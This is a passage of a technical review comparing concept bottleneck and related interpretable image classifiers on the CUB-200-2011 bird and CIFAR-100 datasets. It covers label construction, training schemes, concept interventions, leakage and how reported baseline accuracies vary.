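# Concept-based image classifiers compared on CUB-200-2011 and CIFAR-100: accuracy and consistency of explanations

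## What is a concept-based classifier, and what do the two datasets contain?

A concept-based classifier is an image classifier that first scores features people can name, called *concepts*, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and then predicts the image's class from those scores. The scores also serve as an explanation, because they show which concepts the model found in the image. Researchers often compare these models on two labelled datasets, CUB-200-2011 for birds and CIFAR-100 for objects. They report how often each model picks the right class. Less often, they also report whether similar images get similar explanations and whether the concepts in an explanation actually determined the prediction.

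Given a photograph of a black tern, a waterbird with a dark body, an ordinary classifier outputs only a species name, which doesn't show whether it relied on the wings, the bill or the water in the background. A concept-based classifier first outputs a list of *concept scores*, perhaps 0.95 for "black underparts", 0.90 for "black wing" and 0.03 for "red wing", and then computes the species from that list. If it gets the species wrong, the list may show where the mistake occurred.

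### The general form

The first part of the model is the *backbone*, a network that its makers have usually trained beforehand on a large image collection. It turns the picture into features, which are numbers without names. The backbone in *Concept Flow Models* (2026), for instance, outputs 512 of them per image. A second part turns the features into one score per concept, usually between 0 and 1. The *label head* then turns the concept scores into a class. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, write the whole as a chain:

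image → features → concept scores → label

In a strict concept bottleneck model, the label depends on the image only through the concept scores. Several later designs loosen that condition.

The label head is often a single linear layer. For each class *k* it multiplies every concept score *c* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and the class with the highest total wins:

total for class *k* = *b*ₖ + *w*ₖ₁*c*₁ + *w*ₖ₂*c*₂ + …

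With 112 concepts and 200 species, such a head has 22,400 weights. A person can interpret each one. For example, a large positive weight from "black underparts" to "black tern" means the concept counts as evidence for the species.

*Label accuracy* is the share of test images for which the model picks the right class. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) calls it task accuracy, as do many later papers. *Concept accuracy* is the share of concept predictions that match the concept labels, averaged over concepts and images. It tends to look high because most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model that marked every concept absent would be right more than half the time. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports 96.1% concept accuracy and 72.4% label accuracy for a new model on the bird data. With 112 concepts, 96.1% still means an average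 of four or five wrong concepts per photograph.

### CUB-200-2011

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 60 for most species. The photographs came from the photo site Flickr and were filtered by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Birds suited their purpose because all species share the same basic parts but vary widely in how hard they are to tell apart. Pelicans are easy to distinguish from sparrows, while some sparrow species are hard even for expert birdwatchers to tell apart. The group's program, built before deep networks became standard in the field, named the right species for 10.3% of the uncropped photographs, and for 17.3% when given the true positions of the body parts.

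Each photograph in CUB-200-2011 has a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and labels for 312 attributes. The attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups, such as "belly color", which has 15 options. Five workers clicked on each body part, and the dataset records the median of their clicks. The attribute labels are less reliable because only one worker judged each image, marking every attribute as present or absent and rating their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). These workers were not bird experts, as Koh and colleagues point out, and some chose "red" for a belly where others chose "rufous", a reddish brown.

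These original judgments, given separately for each photograph, are the *image-level labels*. Most work on concept-based classifiers does not train on them. Koh and colleagues replaced them with *class-level labels*, which are the same for every image of a species, in two steps:

1. They took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow gets it.
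2. They dropped every concept that, after the vote, was present in fewer than 10 species. That left 112 of the 312.

The vote reduces noise from individual workers, and the second step removes concepts with too few positive examples to learn from. But the vote also erases real differences within a species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the black tern as an example. Most of its photographs show black underparts and a minority show white ones, but after the vote all black terns are labelled as having black underparts, so a model that correctly scores "white" on a white-bellied bird is marked wrong. A class-level label can also mark a leg colour as present when a branch hides the legs. Saralajew and colleagues found that the class-level labels match the image-level ones for about 82% of image–concept pairs.

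The choice of labels also determines whether the concepts are enough to identify the species. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) uses the same 112 concepts and treats them as a complete set, while Saralajew and colleagues call the dataset incomplete. Both descriptions can be right, because each species has a unique combination of class-level labels, but the labels one worker gave a single photograph are often not enough to identify the species.

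Concept transformers, which explain a label by the attention they give each concept, use a different reduced set of attributes. *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) keeps the 108 attributes that appear in at least 45% of a species' images for at least 9 species. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2023) follows the same procedure, though it gives the second threshold as 8, and divides the 108 into 13 global and 95 spatial concepts. A global concept describes the whole bird, like "perching-like shape" or a black primary colour, and a spatial concept describes one part of it, like a black eye or a yellow forehead. Both thresholds are looser than those of Koh and colleagues, yet the list is shorter, so the groups must have counted differently, perhaps in how they handled attributes that the worker could not see.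 Concept accuracies on the 112 and the 108 attributes are therefore not directly comparable.

The official split of the bird data has 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, but no validation set. Koh and colleagues took their validation images from the training part. Hong and colleagues list 1,000 validation and 4,794 test images, which together make up the official test part, so their label accuracy refers to a somewhat smaller test set. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also warns that some of its images occur in ImageNet, which is used to pretrain many backbones. A backbone may therefore have been trained on some of the test images, which matters most when comparing models whose backbones were pretrained differently.

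### CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100, made by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 colour images in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and a typical CUB photograph has roughly 240 times as many pixels. The classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five, so each image has a fine label such as "maple" and a coarse one such as "trees", but no attributes or part positions. Some of the groupings are rough. Mushrooms are under "fruit and vegetables", as Krizhevsky admits, and rockets are in "vehicles 2" with lawn-mowers.

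A concept-based classifier for CIFAR-100 needs concepts from outside the dataset, and one option is to have a language model write them. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the features that identify each class, the things usually seen around it, and its superclasses. They deleted any phrase too close to a class name, since the concept "orange" would not explain the label "orange". After this and other filters, 824 concepts remained, and the model predicted the 100 classes with 65.1% label accuracy.

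The training signal for these concepts comes from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture and a phrase match, rather than from human labels. Concept accuracy on this version of CIFAR-100 therefore measures agreement with another model. Park, using 892 written concepts with labels from CLIP, reports 85.0% concept accuracy but only 40.0% label accuracy. The present-or-absent values that Park's model passes to the label head do not explain the gap from 65.1%, because Park's comparison model with graded scores reaches only 39.3%. The cause must lie elsewhere in the set-up, possibly in the backbone.

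The concept list also changes from paper to paper. For CIFAR-100, *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses 50 concepts in some experiments and 892 in others, while *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) uses 440. The lists for CUB-200-2011 also vary when researchers don't use the human labels. Oikarinen and colleagues use 211 written concepts, and *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* uses 370.

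The second way to use CIFAR-100 needs no written concepts. Hong and colleagues treat the 100 classes as the concepts and the 20 superclasses as the labels. The explanation then has the form "this picture shows people, because it shows a baby". Rigotti and colleagues had done the same with handwritten digits, where a 7 is odd because it is a 7. On this superclass task the best model of Hong and colleagues reaches 93.0% on the superclasses and 83.4% on the classes, and the second figure plays the part of concept accuracy. (The image counts they list for the dataset add up to 70,000, more than it holds, so the exact split behind these figures is unclear.)

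An advantage of the superclass task is that every concept label is a human-made class label. But the step from concept to label is a fixed lookup, since a baby always belongs to "people", whereas a bird's species follows from many attributes that it shares with other species. The task tests whether a model recognises the finer category as a step towards the coarser one, but it cannot test whether the model explains "baby" by anything visible in the picture.

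Scores from the two uses cannot be compared. Random guessing is right 5% of the time among 20 superclasses and 1% of the time among 100 classes, so 93.0% on superclasses does not indicate a better model than 65.1% on classes. The 83.4% is not comparable with the 65.1% either, although both concern the same 100 classes. In the superclass task, the model trains directly on the class names as concepts, with no written concepts between the image and the class, so the 83.4% is close to an ordinary classification score. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) combines elements of both uses, predicting classes and superclasses with written concepts for each level. An accuracy on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret without knowing what the model had to predict and from which concepts.

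### Baselines, and why these two datasets

An *interpretability baseline* is an existing model against which researchers measure a new interpretable one. Koh and colleagues also trained a control, which they call a standard model, that ignores the concept labels and learns only the species. The gap between its accuracy and the bottleneck's shows how much accuracy is lost by predicting concepts first. Comparisons with earlier interpretable models show whether a new design reduces that loss or gives better explanations. Either comparison reflects the design only if the models share a backbone, a concept list and a set of test images.

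CUB became the usual test dataset because the same photographs are labelled with species names, attributes and part positions. Wah and colleagues noted in 2011 that most attribute datasets lacked locations. Later groups could start from the ready-made 112-concept version. CIFAR-100 has small images that take little compute to train on, and its everyday objects test a method on more than birds. Because it has no attributes, it also suits tests of models that get their concepts from a language model. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists both among the most widely used datasets for testing concept-based explanations, and papers from 2026, including Park's, still report results on both.

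*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the positions of 12 body parts in CUB to test whether a model finds a concept in the right place. CIFAR-100 has no annotations that would allow this test.

| What a test can check | CUB-200-2011 | CIFAR-100 with written concepts | CIFAR-100 superclass task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | Yes, 200 species | Yes, 100 classes | Yes, 20 superclasses |
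| Concept scores against human labels | Yes, class-level or image-level | No, only against another model such as CLIP | Yes, against the 100 class names |
| Whether an attribute is visible in this image | Roughly, from one worker's judgment | No | No attributes to check |
| Whether a concept sits on the right part | Yes, for concepts tied to one of the 15 parts | No | No |
| Whether images of one class get similar explanations | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the explanation is only a class name |

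## How does a concept bottleneck model reach a label, and what happens when a concept is corrected?

Researchers were building image classifiers on named features by 2009. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which a program had no training pictures. They gathered more than 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and used an existing table of how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. A program that had learned the attributes from some animals could then recognise another from its row in the table. In *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*, Branson, Wah and colleagues (2010) had a user answer simple questions about a bird's appearance, as in the game "20 questions". Their program combined the answers with its own analysis of the photograph to choose among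 200 species.

Networks that predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate than the early attribute-based systems. In 2020, Koh and colleagues returned to the older approach with a modern network. Their model predicts the concepts first and lets a user correct them, and they measured how much label accuracy this approach loses.

### Two functions and three ways to train them

Koh and colleagues write the model as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns a photograph *x* into concept scores and *f*, the label head, turns those scores into a label. For CUB-200-2011, they used the 112 class-level concepts, an Inception-v3 backbone pretrained on ImageNet, and a single linear layer as the label head.

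Training needs a measure of error for each function. The *concept loss* penalises wrong concept scores. If a concept is present and the model gives it probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and 2.3 for a score of 0.1. If the concept is absent, the penalty is −log(1 − *p*). The *label loss* applies the same formula to the probability of the correct species. Because absent concepts outnumber present ones by about nine to one, Koh and colleagues gave errors on present concepts more weight. They then compared three training schemes:

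- *Independent*: *g* learns to predict the concept labels from photographs, and *f* separately learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. Only at test time does *f* receive the scores from *g*.
- *Sequential*: *g* learns first, in the same way, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* produces. This lets *f* adapt to the typical errors of *g*.
- *Joint*: both learn at once by minimising the label loss plus *λ* times the concept loss. A large *λ* favours accurate concepts and a small one favours accurate species. For the birds, *λ* was 0.01.

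The last row of the table gives their control, the standard model, which has the same architecture.

| Training scheme | Label error | Label accuracy | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 17.5% | 82.5% | 9.3%, estimated afterwards |

The independent and sequential bottlenecks were between six and seven percentage points less accurate than the standard model at predicting labels, and the joint bottleneck was 2.4 points less accurate. The standard model has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from its internal features. The classifier's concept error was about three times that of the bottlenecks.

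The joint model had the lowest concept error and the lowest label error of the three bottlenecks. Training it to predict the label can also improve its concept predictions, because all images of a species share the same class-level concept labels. Features that help identify the species therefore also help predict those concept labels.

A fifth model predicted the concepts alongside the species instead of before it, and had the lowest label error, 16.2%. So the concept labels are useful for training, and it is requiring the model to predict the species from the concepts that raises the error. In this fifth model, however, the species prediction does not depend on the predicted concepts, so correcting them would not change it.

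The bottleneck models had lower label error than the standard model when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. They paired each species with one kind of place in training, then changed the pairings for the test. The standard model's label error rose to 62.7%, while the bottleneck models' errors were between 48.2% and 49.6%. A concept such as "red wing" occurs in several species, and so against several backgrounds, which makes the background a poorer clue to the concept than to the species.

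### What a correction changes

Correcting a concept is called an *intervention*. It has three steps:

1. The model scores the concepts and predicts a species.
2. A user finds a wrong score and replaces it with the right value.
3. The label head recomputes the species from the edited list.

The backbone does not run again, and no weight in the model changes, so the correction has no effect on the next photograph.

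Suppose a model uses three concepts to choose between two dark birds, the red-winged blackbird and Brewer's blackbird. The photograph shows a red-winged blackbird whose red patch is in shadow. The scores and weights below are invented, and both constants are zero.

| Concept | Score | Weight for red-winged blackbird | Weight for Brewer's blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black underparts | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
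| Red wing | 0.10 | 4 | −3 |
| Yellow eye | 0.30 | −1 | 3 |

The two totals are:

red-winged blackbird: 2 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.30 = 2.0

Brewer's blackbird: 2 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.30 = 2.5

The model predicts Brewer's blackbird with a probability of 62%. The user sees the red patch and changes "red wing" from 0.10 to 1. The totals become 5.6 for the red-winged blackbird and −0.2 for Brewer's blackbird, so the model now predicts the correct species, the red-winged blackbird, with a probability above 99%. The other two concept scores do not change, including the doubtful 0.30 for "yellow eye".

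The example also explains the model's first answer. If the model had scored "red wing" at 1, it would have chosen the other species. Koh and colleagues stress that such an explanation describes how the model's prediction depends on a score, not what causes a bird to belong to a species.

Koh and colleagues adjusted this procedure in two ways for their bird models. In the sequential and joint versions, the label head receives *logits*, the raw scores before the model converts them to values between 0 and 1. No fixed logit value means "certainly present", so they set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its logits in the training data and an absent one to the 5th. They also corrected related concepts together, because the 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as wing colour, and a user who says the wing is red has also indicated whether it is black or white.

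### How far corrections lower the error on birds

Koh and colleagues simulated the user in these tests by looking up the class-level labels, and they corrected the groups in random order. Label error fell substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, because many of the randomly chosen groups were irrelevant to the bird in the picture.

The independent model gained most from corrections, although it started with a higher error than the joint model. Its label head learned from true concept labels, which are what a correction supplies. The joint model's label head learned from logits that the label loss had influenced. When Koh and colleagues gave a joint model's label head probabilities instead of logits, corrections worked better, but the label error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

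Correcting concepts can even make predictions worse. On a set of knee X-rays, a joint model trained with too little weight on the concept loss did slightly worse when given the true concept values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also found that correcting several concepts can raise the error of standard bottlenecks, and attributed this to unrelated information in their concept representations.

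The order in which concepts are corrected greatly affects how quickly the label error falls. Shin and colleagues found that halving the error on CUB took 43 of the 112 concepts when they corrected single concepts in random order, but only 12 when they started with the scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. After 20 corrections, the random order had lowered the error by less than 4 percentage points and the uncertainty order by more than 16. The difference is smaller when each correction covers a whole group of concepts. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when starting with the most uncertain.

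Uncertainty alone can waste a question on a concept that would not change the label. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore gave each remaining concept a priority:

priority = *α* × uncertainty + *β* × influence − *γ* × cost

Influence is how much the probability of the currently leading species is expected to change if the user reveals the concept. Cost matters when some questions need a specialist, such as questions about X-rays. The three weights come from a small validation set. The program recalculates the priorities after every answer.

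In the blackbird example, uncertainty and influence are both reasons to ask about the eye before the wing. The answer "not yellow" would change the totals to 2.3 and 1.6 and also correct the species, though the model would give that species a probability of only 67%. On real photographs, the questions chosen with Chauhan and colleagues' method were about a tail in shadow or the shape of a folded wing, while those in a fixed order were about bill shapes that were already visible.

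Chauhan and colleagues' method beat both random and fixed question orders on CUB. The size of the gain is less clear, because they put the improvement from five answers at 5–10% in their summary and at 20–25% in their results, both across three datasets. An idealised method that used the true species to choose each question did noticeably better, so there was room for improvement.

All these curves depend on how the researchers simulated the user. Shin and colleagues reduced the error on CUB to zero by correcting every concept, but they used class-level concept labels, so a user who enters all 112 has in effect entered the species. The result therefore doesn't prove that the concepts suffice. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the image-level concept labels directly, they reached only about 37% label accuracy.

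Class-level corrections are also a problem for unusual birds, such as the black terns with white underparts. Shin and colleagues found that corrections help the model classify these birds only when the user enters the majority value, "black", which is false for the bird in the picture.

Corrections can also increase error when body parts are hidden. When correcting a concept, Koh and colleagues set it to 0 if the body part was not visible. Shin and colleagues tested this rule on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its level without them. If a black tern's wings are hidden, for example, the 0 for black wings counts as evidence against that species, even though the species has black wings.

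Real users also make mistakes when they correct concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared perfect corrections with less reliable ones on an artificial task about robots. At most one perfect correction per robot raised a standard bottleneck's label accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%. With at most one correction from the benchmark's "expert", accuracy rose to 88.6%, but it was only 86.0% when the expert answered for every uncertain concept. Answers from a language model left accuracy slightly below the original 84.5%.

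### Letting one correction change other scores

In a standard bottleneck, correcting one concept does not change the scores of the others, even though bird features tend to occur together. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too, yet the user has to correct both. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) addressed this by modelling the concept logits with a multivariate normal distribution, predicting both the logits and their covariances, which describe how they vary together. When a user corrects one concept, the model uses these covariances to adjust the others.

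Park replaced the normal distribution with a set of typical concept combinations, called latent classes, which the model learns without species labels. One of them covers uniformly black birds from several families. For each photograph, the model predicts the probability of each latent class and the probability of each concept within it. After a correction, it multiplies the probability of each latent class by the probability of the corrected value within that class, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

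In the blackbird example, suppose the model gives weight 0.1 to a profile with red wings, in which "red wing" has probability 0.9 and "yellow eye" 0.03. It gives weight 0.9 to a profile of plain black birds, in which the two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.33. The weighted averages are roughly the original scores of 0.10 and 0.30. Once the user confirms a red wing, the weights become proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.01, which raises the weight of the red-winged profile to 0.91. The score for "yellow eye" then drops from 0.30 to about 0.06 without the user having to answer another question.

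On CUB, five corrections raised the label accuracy of Park's model from 72.4% to 96.9%. After five corrections, the stochastic model reached 87.5% and a *hard* bottleneck, which passes only present-or-absent values to the label head, reached 76.8%. All three models used a ResNet-18 backbone, and corrections started with the most uncertain concepts.

Part of this gain comes from the dataset, where all images of a species share the same concept labels. A few correct concepts nearly determine the species, and the species determines the remaining concepts. The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-100, where the concept labels come from CLIP and differ between images of a class. Averaged over all stages of correction, Park's model reached 51.0% label accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 48.5% for the better stochastic version and 45.2% for the hard bottleneck.

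Corrections can also carry over from one photograph to another. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past mistakes and their corrections, so the model can reuse a correction when a new image resembles an old one.

### Why an incomplete concept list costs accuracy

If two photographs get the same concept scores, a strict bottleneck must give them the same label. Without "red wing" and "yellow eye", the two blackbirds in the example would have identical totals whatever the weights, and correcting the remaining concept would not help. Shin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data. Correcting every concept brought the label error to zero when the concept list was complete, but about 13% of the labels were still wrong when half of the necessary concepts were missing.

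*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of leaving out concepts by training the same models on CUB with all the concepts and with only a quarter of the concept groups.

| Bottleneck | Label accuracy, all concepts | Label accuracy, a quarter of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, label head receives logits | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Joint, label head receives probabilities | 75.0% | 59.7% |
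| Independent | 60.3% | 44.8% |
| Sequential | 53.4% | 40.0% |

Each model lost between 10 and 16 points. The joint models kept more of their accuracy, probably because the label loss can make their scores carry information about the species that the named concepts do not express. Researchers call this leakage. A logit can carry more of this information than a probability. The 68.4% figure is uncertain because its standard deviation over five training runs was almost 8 points.

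The table also shows that the reported accuracy of these baselines varies widely. With the full list, the independent bottleneck reached 60.3% here, against 76.0% for Koh and colleagues and 70.4% in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). The sequential bottleneck varies even more, from 53.4% to 75.7%, with 69.9% in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*. A new model can therefore appear to beat the concept bottleneck by a few points or by more than 20, depending on which figure it is compared with.

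Koh and colleagues suggested compensating for incomplete concept lists with a side channel that carries information from the image to the label without passing through the concepts. They also pointed out that this channel may carry its own evidence about, for example, a red wing, so changing the "red wing" score would no longer change all the information the model uses about the wing.

### Concept embedding models

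*Concept Embedding Models*, a 2022 paper by an overlapping group that also includes Pietro Barbiero, attaches the extra information to the concepts themselves. Instead of a single number, the label head receives a vector for each concept, known as an *embedding*. For a photograph and a concept such as "red wing", the model works as follows:

1. From the backbone's features, it computes two vectors, **c**⁺ for "present" and **c**⁻ for "absent". In the bird model, each has 16 numbers.
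2. A small scoring function, the same for every concept, takes both vectors and outputs the probability *p* that the concept is present.
3. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to that probability: **c** = *p* **c**⁺ + (1 − *p*) **c**⁻.
4. It joins the mixed vectors of all 112 concepts into one list of 1,792 numbers, from which a linear label head predicts the species.

If *p* is 0.1, the mixture is one tenth "present" and nine tenths "absent". A user who sees that the wing is red sets *p* to 1, and the label head then receives **c**⁺ unmixed.

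Both vectors depend on the photograph. The label head can therefore receive different vectors for two birds with the same score for "red wing", and the model can distinguish species that share all their concept scores. However, the explanation becomes less complete, because the user sees 112 probabilities while the label is computed from 1,792 numbers, most of which have no name.

The model trains jointly on the label loss plus the concept loss. A procedure called *RandInt* simulates corrections during training. For each concept, it has a 25% probability of replacing *p* with the concept's true label. The label head then receives only the vector for the correct state, and the label loss adjusts only that vector. Without *RandInt*, corrections had less effect on the finished model.

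The CUB experiments used a ResNet-34 backbone for every model and averaged five training runs.

| Model | What the label head receives | Label accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | 112 mixed vectors | 77.1% | 75.9–78.1% |
| Trained without concepts | 1,792 unnamed numbers | 73.4% | 71.8–74.7% |
| Fuzzy bottleneck | 112 probabilities | 73.0% | 70.4–76.3% |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 112 probabilities and 1,680 unnamed numbers | 70.7% | 64.3–77.7% |
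| Boolean bottleneck | 112 present-or-absent values | 67.1% | 65.3–68.6% |

The embedding model was the most accurate, ahead of even the network that had no concepts to learn. Its lead over the fuzzy bottleneck is less certain because their intervals overlap slightly. A year later, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared embeddings with a joint bottleneck that passes on logits and found a smaller lead of 0.8 points (79.0% against 78.2%). With only a quarter of the concept groups, the embedding model reached 75.5% and the joint bottleneck 68.4%. Embeddings therefore improve label accuracy mainly when the concept list is incomplete.

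*Concept Embedding Models* reports that an embedding model trained on only 28 randomly chosen concepts reached 76.8% species accuracy, almost the same as with all 112. Much of the information the label head needed must therefore have come through the vectors rather than the named concepts.

The 2022 study introduced a concept alignment score to check whether the vectors still represent their concepts. The score groups photographs with similar vectors for a concept and measures whether the photographs in each group have the same label for that concept. On CUB, the embedding model scored 86.1 out of 100 and the fuzzy bottleneck 80.8. The network without concept training scored 82.1, higher than the fuzzy bottleneck. The study attributes this to some bird concepts occurring mainly in certain species, which means a network that only groups photographs by species scores well. A high score on CUB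 is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents its own concept.

In the 2022 study, corrections helped embedding models more than standard bottlenecks on the face dataset, where the concept list is incomplete. The study's summary reports this result without limiting it to that dataset, but the appendix reports the opposite for correct interventions on CUB. There, they tended to help the fuzzy bottlenecks more, except for the sequential one. A few wrong corrections harmed embedding models less, possibly because even the vector for the wrong state contains information about the species. Corrections hardly affected the hybrid bottleneck, as expected, because its label head can rely on 1,680 numbers that the user cannot edit.

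Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then trained an embedding model to make better use of corrections. Training simulates whole sequences of corrections and penalises a wrong label more heavily at the end of a sequence than at the start. The model also learns which concept to ask about next by imitating an ideal selection rule that has access to the true species. Before any correction, its accuracy on CUB was 76.2–78.0%, slightly below the 79.0% of the ordinary embedding model. With about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, corrected, its accuracy rose by roughly 10% and it outperformed all the other models in the comparison.

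Later designs change what a correction puts into the vector, or how far its effect spreads. When a concept is corrected, probabilistic concept bottleneck models replace its image-based vector with a fixed one learned for "present" or "absent". *Measuring What Matters* found that these two fixed vectors are nearly identical for a concept the model cannot recognise, so correcting it has little effect. Park added latent classes to an embedding model, which raised its accuracy on CUB, averaged over all stages of correction, from 87.5% to 99.3%. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines linked concepts with extra variables for information missing from the concept list, and lets corrections affect those variables too.

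The 77.1% from 2022 was measured with a ResNet-34 backbone. Two years earlier, Koh and colleagues had reported 80.1% for a joint bottleneck, but they used Inception-v3 and retrained their final models on the validation images. With ResNet-18, Park measured 69.6% for concept embeddings and 67.5% for a bottleneck that passes on probabilities. A paper that takes 77.1% as its baseline is therefore comparing its model with a ResNet-34, whatever backbone its own model uses.

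## How can a bottleneck be built when nobody has labelled the concepts?

The bottlenecks described so far learn from photographs that people have labelled with concepts. CIFAR-100 has no concept labels, and labelling 100 concepts in each of its 50,000 training images would take five million judgments. Researchers have therefore taken concept scores from small labelled sets of other images or from models such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each output a vector, and the two vectors point in similar directions when the picture and the text match.

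### Post-hoc bottlenecks

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add concepts to a finished network without changing the network itself. For a concept such as "stripes", the method works as follows:

1. Collect 50 images with stripes and 50 without, from any dataset.
2. Run them through the network to get a feature vector for each image.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector **c** perpendicular to its boundary is the direction in which images become more striped.
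4. Score a new image, with features **f**, by how far it lies along that direction:

score = (**f** · **c**) / ‖**c**‖²

If the network has only two features and **c** is (1, 1), an image with features (3, 1) scores (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, and one with features (0, 1) scores 0.5. These scores can be negative and are not probabilities.

Training fits only the concept directions and the label head, a linear layer with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. For CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 170 concepts from Broden, a collection of images with labelled objects, settings and textures. For CUB, they used the 112 human-labelled concepts and found that a standard bottleneck needed 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar accuracy.

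A second version needs no example images. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the text encoder's vector for the word "stripes" can serve as **c**. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 527 phrases for CIFAR-100 from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". Using these phrases raised label accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%, still 10 points below a linear classifier on the same CLIP features.

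To close the gap, they added an optional *residual path*, a second linear layer that goes straight from the features to the label:

total for each class = total from the concept scores + total from the features

The residual layer trains last, with everything else fixed, so it learns to correct the concept part's mistakes. With the Broden concepts, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 68.0%. At least 16 in every 100 test images therefore get a different label because of unnamed features. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual path changes only wrong predictions, but warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the resulting model as preserving accuracy but being less faithful to the bottleneck.

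In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the original experiments. They confirmed that the method largely preserves accuracy and needs no labelled concept data. They could not confirm the claim that users can improve the whole model, not just one prediction, by editing how it uses a concept.

### Label-free bottlenecks

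The text-based version works only when the backbone is CLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues removed this restriction by using CLIP as a teacher for a different network. They start from the phrases that GPT-3 lists for each class and delete those longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and those that match no training image well.

CLIP then rates every remaining phrase against every training image. For image *i* and phrase *j*, the rating is the dot product of the two vectors:

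*P*ᵢⱼ = image vector of *i* · text vector of *j*

A new linear layer learns to produce similar scores from the backbone's features. It doesn't have to reproduce the ratings exactly, only their pattern across images. For each concept, the program lists the layer's scores for all training images and CLIP's ratings for the same images, rescales both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cubes every number. The layer learns to maximise the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional:

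similarity = (*q*³ · *p*³) / (‖*q*³‖ ‖*p*³‖)

Here *q* is the rescaled list of scores and *p* is the rescaled list of ratings. Cubing makes the clearest examples count most, since it turns 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged. The program drops any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on validation images.

Finally, the label head is trained on the finished concept scores. Oikarinen and colleagues set its penalty so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights. Training fits the concept layer and the head, while the backbone and CLIP stay fixed.

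The concept scores inherit CLIP's mistakes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, which still uses this model as a baseline in November 2026, calls CLIP's concept labels noisy. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* describes a later variant that also predicts where in the image each concept occurs.

### LaBo

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, rejected the residual path because it effectively combines the bottleneck with an ordinary classifier. Their model, LaBo, uses many more concepts instead. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class when given prompts such as "describe the color of the" followed by the class name. A smaller language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and a program removes the class names.

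LaBo then chooses 50 phrases per class. If *S* is the set of all candidates for a class and *C* the chosen set, it looks for the *C* that maximises

*F*(*C*) = *α* × Σ *D*(*c*) + *β* × Σ max sim(*s*, *c*)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases *c*. *D* measures how well a phrase distinguishes between classes. To compute it, LaBo averages CLIP's ratings of the phrase over each class's images, rescales these averages to add up to 1, and takes the negative entropy. A phrase that matched only one class would get 0, the maximum, and one that matched all 100 classes equally would get −log 100, or −4.6.

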